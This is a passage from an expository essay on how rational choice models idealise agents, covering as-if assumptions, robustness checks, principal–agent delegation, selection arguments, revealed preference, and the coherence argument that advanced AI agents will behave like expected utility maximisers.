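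Popper's rationality principle is closer to a minimalist idealisation, because the factors that make the difference are all in the situation and the principle connects them to what people do. It is not a Galilean idealisation, since Popper did not expect anyone to correct it later.

### Friedman's billiard player

In 1953, the economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of false assumptions. He observed that an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he had worked out the paths of the balls from the laws of physics. The player makes no such calculations and, as Lehtinen and Kuorikoski put it, is probably thinking about using light force and a little top-spin to set up his next shot. Yet the physics is a better guide to where the balls will go than his thoughts are. Friedman argued that economists may likewise assume that firms maximise profits with full information, as long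 as the predictions are good.

Lehtinen (2013), in *Three kinds of 'as-if' claims*, calls an assumption *realistic* if it names the right causes of the behaviour and *accurate* if it describes the behaviour correctly. Friedman's account of the player is accurate but not realistic. The adviser's model is too, if the workers report cracks exactly when the expected utilities favour reporting but do so out of habit. An assumption can also name a real cause and still be inaccurate. For example, the workers may want the bonus but also dislike paperwork, and so report less often than someone who cared only about the bonus.

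Economists use the words "as if" for several purposes, and Lehtinen sorts them by what the speaker is committed to:

- Alan Kirman writes that people are not optimisers but behave "as if" they optimise. On Lehtinen's reading, this description of their behaviour is inaccurate, and the modeller thinks that the inaccuracy will not affect the result.
- If we say that a stone falls as if it were in a vacuum, we mean that the air makes little difference to its fall. This claim is accurate enough, at least for stones.
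- In one of Lehtinen's own models, voters act as if they had calculated probabilities from imperfect signals about what other voters want. They do not calculate anything, but the model may still describe their votes accurately. Friedman's billiard player seems to belong here.
- When Ken Binmore says that Eve chooses as though she were maximising expected utility, he takes no position on what happens in her mind.

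The last of these is an ordinary part of decision theory and does not admit to any falsehood, since utilities only represent preferences.

Lehtinen recommends finding out which claim someone is making by removing the "as if" and looking at what remains, such as "people optimise". The speaker does not assert this, but he may be asserting that people's behaviour matches the description, or only that the model's result is correct. An experiment in which people fail to optimise would refute the claim about behaviour. It would not count against Kirman's view, since he says that people are not optimisers, but he still has to show that their failures don't affect the result.

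Friedman's standard of successful prediction does not supply that argument. Suppose the adviser's model correctly predicted how many reports a £50 bonus would bring in. The prediction may have come true because the workers wanted the money, or because the managers happened to stop retaliating in the same month. The adviser needs to know which before recommending a £500 bonus. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski make a related point about the billiard player. We trust the physics because he would not be an expert if his shots did not go roughly where it predicts, and an economist who says "as if" needs a comparable reason to expect accuracy. For firms, Friedman's reason was that competition weeds out those that fail to maximise profits, which is an argument about selection rather than about how anyone reasons.

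Popper also defended the assumption that firms maximise profits, but on different grounds. Business people who answered researchers' questionnaires gave other motives for their decisions, and some philosophers concluded that the theory was merely a tool for prediction. As Miller recounts, Popper thought that the theory was approximately true of the situation firms are in, and that managers' reports of their motives were not necessarily relevant to testing it. On the explanatory reading, by contrast, the worker's own account of why she reported the crack was strong evidence.

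### How to check whether a false assumption matters

Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealisation harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted effect. Robustness analysis is a way to find out. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski recommend it for rational choice models in particular, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Derive the model's result and state it exactly.
2. Choose an assumption that is false or doubtful.
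3. Replace it with another assumption and leave the rest of the model alone.
4. Derive the result again.

If a result stays the same when the original assumption is replaced, it does not depend on using that assumption rather than the replacement. The result may still be false, because another assumption may be wrong. If the result changes, the modeller needs independent evidence for the original assumption.

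Simon criticised Duverger's law because the usual explanation relies on voters who want to avoid wasting their votes. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski point out that two large parties can dominate a parliament even without such voters. If a third party has 15% support in every district and each of its rivals has between 35% and 50%, the third party wins no seats even if all its supporters vote for it sincerely. If some of them desert it for a party with a chance of winning, the two large parties do better still. The law is therefore fairly robust to changes in how voters behave, although its strength depends on what they do.

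However, a result that held under every possible change would explain nothing. A model explains a result only if the result depends on something in the model and this dependence matches a causal relation in the world. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski therefore want modellers to look for the changes that alter a result as well as those that don't. If the link between an election rule and the number of parties holds under many changes to the voters but breaks when we change the rule, the rule explains the number of parties.

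### When should an owner let a worker decide?

The political scientist Gailmard (2012), in *Accountability and Principal-Agent Models*, describes principal–agent theory as a flexible family of models rather than a single set of assumptions. In *Principal Agent Models of Legal Institutions*, Gailmard (2013) uses one of the simplest of these models, taken from his teaching, to show why a principal might let an agent with different aims make a decision.

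Suppose a fault in the brake factory has a severity from 1 to 5, with each level equally likely, and only the worker who inspects the parts can see the severity. The owner wants the size of the recall to equal the severity, and he loses 1 for each unit above or below it. The worker is more cautious and wants the recall to be one unit larger than the owner does. The owner can choose the size himself, without knowing the severity, or leave the choice to her.

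If the owner decides alone, his best choice is 3.

| Severity | Owner's choice | His loss | Worker's choice | His loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **1.2** | | **1** |

He does better by letting her decide. Her recalls are always slightly larger than he would like, but they vary exactly with the severity, which his own choice cannot do.

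The model includes a perfectly rational worker, so we can now relax that assumption. Say that with probability *e* she ignores what she has seen and picks a whole number from 1 to 5 at random. There are 25 equally likely combinations of severity and random choice, and the distances between them add up to 40, so a random choice costs the owner 1.6 on average. His average loss from delegating is then:

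(1 − *e*) × 1 + *e* × 1.6 = 1 + 0.6*e*

This stays below 1.2 as long as *e* is less than one third. The worker could pick at random three times out of ten, and the owner would still be right to leave the decision to her.

Now suppose she is perfectly rational again but wants two units more than he does. If he delegates, he loses 2 every time, far more than the 1.2 he loses by deciding for himself, so he should not delegate. In general, if she wants *b* units more, he loses *b* by delegating, so he should delegate only when *b* is below 1.2. Even a worker who always picked at random would be better for him than one who wants two units more, since he would lose only 1.6 on average. The result that he should delegate still holds when she makes a good deal of random error, but not when her goal changes from one extra unit to two.

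The errors do have to be random. Suppose she wants one unit more, as before, but relies on a gauge that reads one unit too high. She will choose a recall two units above the true severity, and the owner will lose 2, as if her goal had changed. If the gauge reads one unit too low, her mistake cancels out her caution and he loses nothing. The owner cannot tell a consistent mistake from a different goal by looking only at her choices.

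We can test the other assumptions in the same way. If the owner's loss is the square of the distance, large misses hurt him disproportionately. He then loses 2 on average by deciding alone and 1 + 3*e* by delegating, so delegation is again better as long as *e* is below one third. But the result depends on how much the worker knows that the owner does not. If severity can only be 2, 3 or 4, the owner loses just two thirds of a unit on average by choosing 3 himself, and he should keep the decision. The model's explanation of delegation is therefore that the owner puts up with a worker who disagrees with him because he would otherwise have to guess.

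The worker's options matter as well. Gailmard then lets the owner forbid any policy above 5, since the owner never wants one. The worker now has to choose 5 when the severity is 5, and the owner's average loss falls from 1 to 0.8.

| Worker | Free choice | No recall above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants one unit more | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wants one unit more, picks at random 20% of the time | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Wants one unit more, picks at random 50% of the time | 1.3 | 1.2 |
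| Wants two units more | 2 | 1.4 |

With the limit in place, delegation is better than deciding alone as long as she picks at random less than half the time. It still fails if she wants two units more, but a tighter restriction can make it work. If the owner allows only recalls of 2.1 or 4, he loses 0.64 on average with a worker who wants one unit more and 1.02 with one who wants two. A change of goal therefore rules out giving her a free choice, but not a restricted one.

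An owner who uses this model needs better evidence about what his worker wants than about how well she reasons. Similarly, Heyes and Kapur's regulator needed to know why employees came forward.

If owners in some industry rarely delegate, a theorist can infer from this alone that their workers must want two units more, or that the owners must already know a good deal about severity. Gailmard concedes that some principal–agent model will fit almost any situation, and that researchers can test particular models but not the whole family. Popper's advice to blame the description of the situation whenever a model fails carries the same danger as the added preferences Hodgson complained about, unless the researcher has separate evidence for the new description.

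### Why idealisations are hard to undo

Correcting the delegation model took one line of algebra. Knuuttila and Morgan argue that correcting a model is rarely so easy, because scientists usually build a small, coherent model rather than start with a full description of the world and remove parts of it. Scientists may then have to rebuild the model to add anything to it.

Much of the difficulty comes from the phrase "other things being equal". Following Marcel Boumans, Knuuttila and Morgan distinguish between factors a modeller assumes to be absent, factors she considers too small to matter, and factors she holds constant. Putting back an absent factor may change the factors already in the model. If the brake factory's workers form a union, for example, the union might protect them from retaliation, change what they want, and give the owner another source of information about faults. Factors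 held constant pose a different problem because the modeller often has no data on how they vary.

Small factors can add up, so errors in two assumptions can each seem harmless when tested alone but together change whether the owner should delegate. Suppose the worker wants 1.1 units more than the owner, instead of 1. That alone raises the owner's loss from delegating to 1.1, and he should still delegate. If she wants exactly one unit more but picks at random a quarter of the time, he loses 1.15 and should still delegate. But if she wants 1.1 units more and also picks at random a quarter of the time, he loses 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1.225, and he should decide for himself.

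Sometimes nobody knows what the corrected assumption should be. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight gave "economic man" perfect knowledge and foresight to explore what full rationality would involve. Knight distinguished risks, to which we can attach probabilities, from a deeper uncertainty about which we know nothing, and it isn't obvious how to correct the model by adding the second kind. He later said that his economic man was in effect a slot machine, with no intelligence at all. An agent who already knows everything has nothing to work out, so to correct the model, as Knuuttila and Morgan observe, Knight would have had to put reasoning back into it, which is a much bigger job than adding uncertainty about the future.

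Assuming that the worker picks at random with probability *e* relaxes the assumption of perfect rationality, but it is also an idealisation and has a similar defect. Tired or careless inspectors make systematic errors, such as missing small cracks more often than large ones or repeating whatever they wrote last time.

Luo and Chua think such a check can still be worth making. They agree with Knuuttila and Morgan that nobody has a complete description of the world to return to, but they deny that a modeller needs one. Sommerfeld corrected Bohr's treatment of the electron's speed while still modelling the proton without internal structure, and physicists could learn from the comparison without a theory of the proton's interior. A partial correction can justify a model within a limited range. By that standard, we have learnt that the owner's decision to delegate still holds when one kind of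 error occurs at a rate of up to one third.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete correction, but it is less reassuring for social scientists than for physicists. Sommerfeld had relativity, which was a better theory of fast-moving bodies than Newton's. Random choice is a different theory of inspectors from rational choice, but not a better one. The delegation model would pass a more convincing test if the worker's mistakes had a realistic source.

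Schumacher and Thysen (2022), in *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations*, come closer to this. The agent in their model has a mistaken picture of how the principal's project works. She fits this picture to the true statistics and uses it to predict what would happen if she acted differently, so her beliefs can be systematically biased. Under mild restrictions, she is still right about the outcome of the action the contract leads her to take, and the best contract for the principal does not exploit her. The agent's errors come from a kind of misunderstanding that people really have, and part of the standard account still holds.

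### When the idealisation removes the subject

A more radical objection starts from people's limited time and memory. Christopher Cherniak argued in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality* that traditional theories of rationality describe an ideal that no finite agent could reach. They may require, for instance, that an agent's beliefs be consistent. A computer that checked this by going through every combination of true and false, at a billion combinations a second, would take about eighteen minutes for beliefs about 40 independent statements and about 40 trillion years for beliefs about 100.

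The philosopher C. A. Hooker, in discussing Cherniak, separates idealisations that only simplify a quantity from those that collapse essential structure. We can reverse the first sort gradually, as when we add friction little by little to a frictionless pendulum and its behaviour moves away from the ideal. This doesn't work for the second sort, because the theory no longer contains the parts we would need. Hooker takes Cherniak's argument to show that ideal rationality belongs with the second sort. A person who can't check all her beliefs has to decide which to check, what to keep in mind and when to stop thinking. An ideal agent never faces these problems, so a theory of ideal agents has no way to represent the habits and shortcuts people use to solve them.

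Miller's account of idealisation helps to explain why this is easy to miss. In the ideal gas model, physicists treat molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that do not attract each other, so they need not mention what is inside the molecules, although in a real gas it affects the forces between them. Similarly, an adviser who assumes that workers always find their best option has no reason to mention their memory or attention. The model contains no false description of either, but only because the idealisation has made them irrelevant.

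Whether this matters depends on what the adviser wants to know. It probably doesn't matter to the owner who is deciding whether to delegate, because only the worker's choice of recall affects him, and he can ask how often and how far it will miss. But it does matter if the firm wants to know whether a one-page reporting form would bring in more reports than the present twelve-page one. An ideal worker takes in twelve pages as easily as one, so the model predicts that the change will make no difference. Adding random errors won't help, because a worker who errs at random with probability *e* errs equally often with either form. To study the form, the adviser needs a different model that includes the limits on attention that the rationality assumption removed.

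## Explanations that rest on circumstances and selection

If Friedman was right that competition eliminates firms that fail to maximise profits, the surviving firms will maximise profits whether or not any manager has tried to. This suggests a position between the explanatory and idealising readings. A rational choice model might correctly explain some behaviour without describing anyone's mind, because the explanation is externalist, meaning that it lies in the agent's circumstances.

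### Firms, parties and peasants

The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn defended externalist explanations in their 1994 article "Rational Choice and Social Theory". They held that rational choice theory is most credible where scarcity leaves people very few options, as Protevi (2016) explains in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*.

Peasants who live on the edge of starvation avoid risk, and Satz and Ferejohn, drawing on James Scott's work, explain this by the peasants' position. Suppose, with invented figures, that a family needs 10 sacks of rice a year and can't store a surplus. Its usual seed always yields 11 sacks. A new seed yields 20 sacks in four years out of five and 5 sacks in the other, an average of 17. The family plants the usual seed, whether the parents are timid, attached to the old ways or good at arithmetic. Of the families that planted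 the new seed every year, only about one in nine would get through ten harvests. A landlord with three years' rice in her barn could survive a bad harvest from either seed, so we can't predict her choice without knowing something about her.

Firms differ from consumers in a similar way. A firm in a competitive market has to keep its costs down whoever runs it, so a new manager will probably make much the same decisions as the old one. A shopper who pays too much for jam loses only a few pence and can carry on as before. Political parties have to win votes to hold office, and their behaviour is much easier to predict than that of an individual voter, who loses almost nothing by backing a hopeless candidate.

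In these cases Satz and Ferejohn deduce agents' interests from the positions they occupy, instead of asking them what they want. For example, they deduce an interest in profit from the position of a firm. Some psychology remains, because the peasants must at least want to live and the manager must want to stay in business. But almost everyone in those positions has these goals, so the theorist can take them for granted.

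Satz and Ferejohn are moderate externalists. They reject the radical view that mental states cause nothing and that beliefs and desires are posits that help us predict behaviour. They accept that the manager has beliefs and desires, and that a psychologist may be able to explain her decision to cut prices by citing them. That explanation would leave out the fact that any other manager in her place would have had to cut prices too.

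Methodological individualists object that social events consist of what individuals do, so explanations should start with individuals. Satz and Ferejohn reply that the best starting point depends on the question. For example, Émile Durkheim explained suicide by how many social ties people had, which someone who looked only at individuals could miss. But Satz and Ferejohn require a structural explanation to be compatible with at least one account of what the individuals are doing. This requirement is weak, since that account could be false of the people concerned. Harbecke thinks economists should study how people decide because very different minds could produce the same trades. Satz and Ferejohn take the same fact as a reason to look at the market. Both can be right, because Harbecke wants to know why these people traded, while Satz and Ferejohn want to know why almost anyone would have.

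### Alchian on which firms survive

Satz and Ferejohn suggest that people's surroundings select for behaviour suited to those surroundings, much as natural selection does. The economist Armen Alchian had described how such selection could work on firms in "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory". Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read him as holding that firms cannot operate as rational profit maximisers because managers know too little about the future.

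Alchian (1950) began with an extreme model in which nobody has any foresight or motive. In his example, thousands of motorists leave Chicago by roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict this without knowing anything about the drivers. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will move there too, because the stranded cars there can start again, although no driver has changed her route. Alchian then made the model more realistic by letting firms imitate each other and learn by trial and error.

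A firm can survive without making the largest possible profit. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) quotes Alchian's criterion: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." So how close the surviving firms come to maximising depends on how hard it is to make any profit.

Suppose five brake factories each inspect a different share of their parts, chosen because the founder happened to like the number. Making a part costs £10. If a factory inspects a share *r* of its parts, inspection adds £4*r* to the cost of each part, and missed faults add £0.16/*r*.

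| Share inspected | Cost per part | Profit at a price of £14 | Profit at £12.50 | Profit at £11.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £13.40 | £0.60 | −£0.90 | −£1.60 |
| 10% | £12.00 | £2.00 | £0.50 | −£0.20 |
| 20% | £11.60 | £2.40 | £0.90 | £0.20 |
| 40% | £12.00 | £2.00 | £0.50 | −£0.20 |
| 80% | £13.40 | £0.60 | −£0.90 | −£1.60 |

At £14 all five factories survive, so we can infer very little about how a factory inspects from its survival. At £11.80 only one survives, and it inspects 20%, exactly the share that a perfectly informed profit maximiser would choose. Its founder may have picked that figure because 20 was her lucky number. According to Econlib's *Armen A. Alchian*, Alchian thought that the managers of surviving firms came close to maximising profits "by luck or by design".

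Economists have disagreed about what Alchian showed. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire his article for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits. In the example, the mainstream reading fits a price of £11.80 but fits £14 poorly.

Selection also requires variation. Suppose the courts make faults four times as expensive, so that it is now cheapest to inspect 40% of parts, at a cost of £13.20 each. If every remaining factory inspects 20%, competition cannot favour the 40% rate until some factory tries it, whereas a profit maximiser would switch at once. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train AI agents, is also a form of selection.

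### Self-interest on standby

Few social patterns have faced competition like this. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, Philip Pettit (2000) accepts selection explanations for some features of firms but finds them implausible for social institutions in general. He also thinks that rational choice theorists struggle to explain behaviour outside the market. They explain voting or friendship by calculations of personal advantage, but most people return a phone call because it would be rude not to. Gary Becker suggested that people may maximise unconsciously, but Pettit finds it outrageous to suppose that unconscious self-interest runs through all of human life.

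Pettit proposes that self-interest is usually inactive but ready to take over. People mostly do what their culture and habits suggest. If this is about to seriously harm their interests, "alarm bells" ring and they start to think about their own advantage. A situation might set off the alarm because it is unfamiliar, because it resembles one in which they got hurt before, or because their peers are doing noticeably better. Once people think about their own advantage, they usually act on it, though Pettit allows that some will sacrifice themselves.

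The worker who reports a crack because her father would have done so may be like this. On the utilities given earlier, a maximiser stops reporting once the chance of a bad name passes 46.25%. At 50%, a report is worth 60 to her and silence is worth 63. Pettit's worker may not notice such a small loss and may go on reporting. At 90%, a report is worth only 28. By then she has probably seen what happened to colleagues who reported faults, and she stops to think. The two accounts predict the same behaviour when the risk is small or very large, but not in between, so an observer could test them against each other.

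Even if self-interest plays no part in people's decisions on an ordinary day, it may explain why they would go on doing something if their usual reasons for doing it weakened. Pettit compares self-interest to posts on either side of a rolling ball. The ball rolls in a straight line and never touches the posts, so they don't explain why it started or why it keeps going. They do explain why it would return to its course if something knocked it aside. Pettit calls this resilience.

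Pettit reads the philosopher David Lewis's theory of convention as saying that drivers keep to one side of the road out of habit, but that conscious reasoning would correct the habit if it ever stopped serving their desires. Pettit's more contentious example is slavery in the American South. Slave-holders described their duties in more or less religious terms, and he grants that they may have been sincere. Their economic interests would still explain why emancipationists never caused more than a temporary crisis before the Civil War.

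We can easily push a ball to check whether posts will stop it. To check the standby explanation of slave-holding, a historian would need to find owners who kept slaves for the money after their religious convictions had weakened or turned against slavery. Without such cases, the explanation is only a conjecture. Pettit says it is an empirical question whether self-interest takes over when the alarm rings, but his evidence is mostly a long tradition in political thought which holds that few people resist temptation. He cites Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible and so lets him do wrong without being punished.

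Resilience need not depend on self-interest alone. Suppose a government reduces the penalties for a crime because research shows that harsh sentences do more harm than good. Sooner or later someone commits a shocking offence of that kind, the newspapers report it, and the public is outraged. Politicians who want to keep their seats then call for harsher sentences, and the old penalties return. An economist who assumed that everyone involved was rational would predict this result correctly but misidentify part of its cause, because the politicians may be calculating but the public is acting out of anger.

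Pettit's earlier book, *The Common Mind*, was more critical of rational choice theory. In *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 1*, Ferejohn (2003) reconstructs the book's argument that the theory cannot give genuine causal accounts of action. People deliberate using the concepts of their culture and look for choices they can justify to others, and in doing so they sometimes change their goals, which rational choice theory takes as given.

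This argument is also a problem for Pettit's standby account. When a threat to her interests prompts the worker to deliberate, she may ask herself what she could say to the driver of a car with cracked brakes, and find that she cares about honesty more than she had realised. Self-interest would then not correct her behaviour. Changes of goal matter less in the cases Satz and Ferejohn prefer, because a manager who stops valuing profit will soon lose the firm.

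In the same symposium, Uskali Mäki examined Pettit and Frank Jackson's broader claim that structural and rational choice explanations can coexist because they supply different information. Mäki asked how this claim bears on economists' attempts to extend their explanations to the rest of social science. The claim seems to offer those economists less than they want. If self-interest explains only why people would keep voting should the habit weaken, someone else still has to explain why they vote.

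### Can a pattern of choice cause anything?

Revealed preference theorists define an agent's preferences by her pattern of choice, so her preferences seem unable to explain her choices. Ken Binmore accepts that they can't, because in his view we say that an agent prefers an option because she chooses it. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues that he concedes too much. She treats a revealed preference as a disposition to choose the same option in the same type of situation. She also assumes a counterfactual theory of explanation, on which, roughly, one thing causally explains another if changing the first would have changed the second.

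Her main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Households from two groups occupy squares on a grid, so each has up to eight neighbours. A household stays if the share of its neighbours from its own group is at least some threshold, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square that meets the threshold. If the threshold is 40%, a household with four of its eight neighbours from its own group stays. If a household from the other group replaces one of those four, the share falls to 37.5% and the first household moves too, which may push its former neighbours below their own thresholds. With groups of roughly equal size, the households end up segregated if the threshold is above one third and randomly mixed if it is below. The amount of segregation therefore depends on the disposition, and on the counterfactual theory this dependence is enough for a causal explanation.

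Citing a disposition may not be enough for a good explanation. The speed of a car depends on how far the driver presses the pedal, but someone who wants to understand cars will ask about the engine. Vredenburgh replies that more general explanations are better, and that a disposition can be more general than any of the states of mind behind it.

We can test this on two households with a threshold of 40%. The first dislikes the other group, while the second enjoys a mixed neighbourhood but wants enough neighbours who speak its language. Both stay when four of their eight neighbours belong to their own group and leave when only three do. If we replaced every hostile household on the grid with a sociable one, the households would make the same moves and the city would end up just as segregated. Explaining the segregation by hostility would wrongly imply that it could not have happened without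 hostility. In this case Vredenburgh is right that the disposition makes the difference.

Now suppose the council opens a club where people can meet others who speak their language. The sociable household may now stay with three neighbours out of eight, or even one, while the hostile household still leaves. Their earlier choices don't distinguish the two households. Vredenburgh concedes that psychological explanations can cover new options and behavioural ones cannot. She also grants that psychology often explains an individual's choice better, and argues mainly about patterns across many people.

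Even for those patterns, the thresholds have to stay the same while people's reasons change. Vredenburgh argues that they probably did in the society Schelling wrote about, because group identity and a stable ideology kept the behaviour from changing. This is plausible, but it is a claim about American history for which the model provides no evidence.

Daniel Hausman has objected that the explanation still involves psychology, because a household responds to its neighbours only if it has beliefs about who they are. He concludes that a preference must also be a mental state, since only a mental state could combine with a belief to produce a choice. Vredenburgh answers that he assumes this without showing it. Her answer protects the idea of a behavioural preference, but households' beliefs still matter, since a false rumour about who is moving in could lead everyone on a street to leave.

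She also thinks that behavioural explanations do well when the environment accounts for most of the behaviour. Herbert Simon described an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, because the ant keeps turning to avoid pebbles and steep little dunes. Simon said that the complexity belongs to the beach. If we know that the ant is heading home and can find its way, the shape of the beach explains why its path is so irregular.

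### Lifting the constraint

We can learn a lot about the beach from the ant's path, but very little about what the ant would do on a smooth floor. The brake factories raise the same problem. Suppose the price has been £11.80 for years and three factories remain, all inspecting 20% of their parts. One manager worked out that this was the most profitable share. Another copies her. The third is a perfectionist who wants to inspect far more but can't afford to. The assumption that they maximise profits fits all three perfectly, even though they inspect 20% for different reasons.

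Then the government puts a tariff on foreign brakes and the price rises to £14. The first manager still inspects 20%. The perfectionist raises her inspection rate to 80% and makes a smaller profit of 60p a part, which is enough for her. The copier's choice depends on whom she copies now. An observer could not have predicted from their record under the old price what each manager would do.

More evidence of the same sort would not have helped. If the observer starts out thinking a manager is equally likely to be a profit seeker or a perfectionist, he should still think so after watching her inspect 20% for ten years at £11.80, because both types would do that. Suppose that at £14 a profit seeker inspects 20% nine times out of ten and a perfectionist one time in ten. If he sees her inspect 20% just once at this price, he should raise his probability that she is a profit seeker to 90%.

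Satz and Ferejohn argued, in Protevi's summary, that rational choice theory predicts best where people have little choice, and that it is a mistake to build a theory of human psychology from those cases. In a later reply to Green and Shapiro, they allowed that the mechanism behind people's actions may be independent of context only within certain classes of choices.

Pettit's account makes prediction even harder. When a constraint disappears, mistakes have milder consequences, and people see fewer signs that their interests are at risk. They then have less reason to consider their own advantage, and their behaviour depends more on habit and culture, which the rational choice model left out.

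## Whether consistent choice makes an agent a utility maximiser

A brake factory that survives at £11.80 a part behaves like a profit maximiser, whatever its manager wants. Some people who worry about advanced AI make the similar but much more general argument that any agent that avoids throwing away things it wants must behave like an expected utility maximiser. If they are right, we already know something about very capable machines that nobody has built yet. The argument relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

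### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 60% chance of thanks and a 40% chance of a bad name. We write L ≽ M if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and L ≻ M if she strictly prefers L. The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for a lottery that gives her L with probability p and N otherwise. There are four axioms, and the first two are the familiar conditions for consistent preferences:

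- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: if L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p between 0 and 1. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which one she prefers.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then for some p and q between 0 and 1, pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M and M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N. She will give up M for a good enough chance of L, but not if N becomes too likely.

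An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome ω a number u(ω) such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability of ω in L. Each sum is an expected utility. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, adds that the numbers are unique apart from their zero and scale, so au + b works as well as u for any positive a.

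The brake worker relied on the continuity axiom when she found a gamble exactly as good as staying silent and not being found out, which gave that outcome a utility of 70. The independence axiom justifies weighting utilities by their probabilities and adding them up.

The theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can represent her as ranking lotteries by the expected value of a utility function u. It does not follow that she calculates anything, or that u causes her choices. We construct u from her preferences, so it can hardly have produced them.

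In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the point without lotteries. Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the liver and turns down the machine, he saves two fewer people and spends $900,000 more than if he had done the reverse. Once he has corrected every mistake like this, his choices will fit some price per life, perhaps $500,000. He will accept projects that cost less than that per life and reject those that cost more, apart from projects too large for his budget.

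But Robert may never have thought of a price. He may find the idea repugnant, and just move money around until he can't see how to save more lives. If nothing on his list costs between $500,000 and $600,000 a life, his choices fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well.

### Money pumps

None of the four axioms is about loss. To show that violating an axiom is bad for an agent, philosophers use money pumps, which are series of trades that each appeal to the agent but together leave her worse off.

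Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because the number for onion would have to be greater than itself. She starts with a mushroom slice and will pay a penny to swap any slice for one she prefers.

| Swap | Slice she now has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | 0p |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 1p |
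| Pineapple for onion | Onion | 2p |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | 3p |

She has her original slice back and is 3p poorer. After a hundred rounds she will have lost £3. Her strategy is dominated, because keeping the slice would have left her with the same pizza and more money.

This pump works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. Suppose the diner knows all three offers in advance, and the seller leaves as soon as she refuses one. She can work out that if she takes the onion slice, she will then swap it for mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she refuses the second offer and keeps the pineapple slice. She has paid a penny for a slice she prefers to her first one, so she is no worse off. A money pump is therefore more persuasive if it also works on agents who look ahead. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended the axioms with arguments of that kind in a 2022 book.

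A different money pump works against agents who violate independence. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If nothing has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be above 0.9 and the second requires it to be below 0.9. This is a version of the Allais paradox, and Arbital turns it into a pump with a coin and a switch. If the coin lands heads, you get nothing. If it lands tails, you get $1 million with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A gives you a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives you a 45% chance of $5 million, so if you have these preferences, you pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands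 tails, you prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move the switch back. Compared with leaving the switch at A, you lose one penny if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails.

### The coherence argument for advanced AI

A coherence argument applies this reasoning to machines. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who rejects the argument, sets it out in roughly the following way (writing in 2023 as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*):

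1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI agents as maximising expected utility.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise by citing a large family of theorems, each linking a kind of self-defeating behaviour to a kind of inconsistency. He admits that his own demonstrations are not proofs. He thinks the real argument for weighting utilities by probabilities is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he doesn't know how to reduce to a simple example.

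He is also fairly cautious about the second premise, because perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But if a machine is much cleverer than we are, we may be unable to spot its remaining mistakes, and then it will look consistent to us. His conclusion is about how a powerful machine would probably look from the outside, at least approximately.

Levine gives two reasons to expect agents that fit the model. First, competition may eliminate agents that pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started, which generalises Alchian's argument about firms. Second, reinforcement learning gives the training process an explicit objective, the reward. However, Levine notes that an agent often does not adopt the reward as its goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. The agent may therefore have a different objective or none.

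Levine also objects that an exact maximiser would need unlimited computing power, and sets out a rival model from neuroscience, in which an agent is an active predictor. This agent makes do with approximate beliefs. Its goal is a probability distribution g over the things it might observe, with high probabilities for the things it would like to observe. The "surprise" of an observation x is −log g(x). The agent picks the course of action with the lowest value of

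expected surprise − expected information about the hidden state of the world.

An animal whose goal distribution g is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it looks for warmth. Without the information term, the agent is an expected utility maximiser whose utility for x is log g(x). Including the term can change what the agent does.

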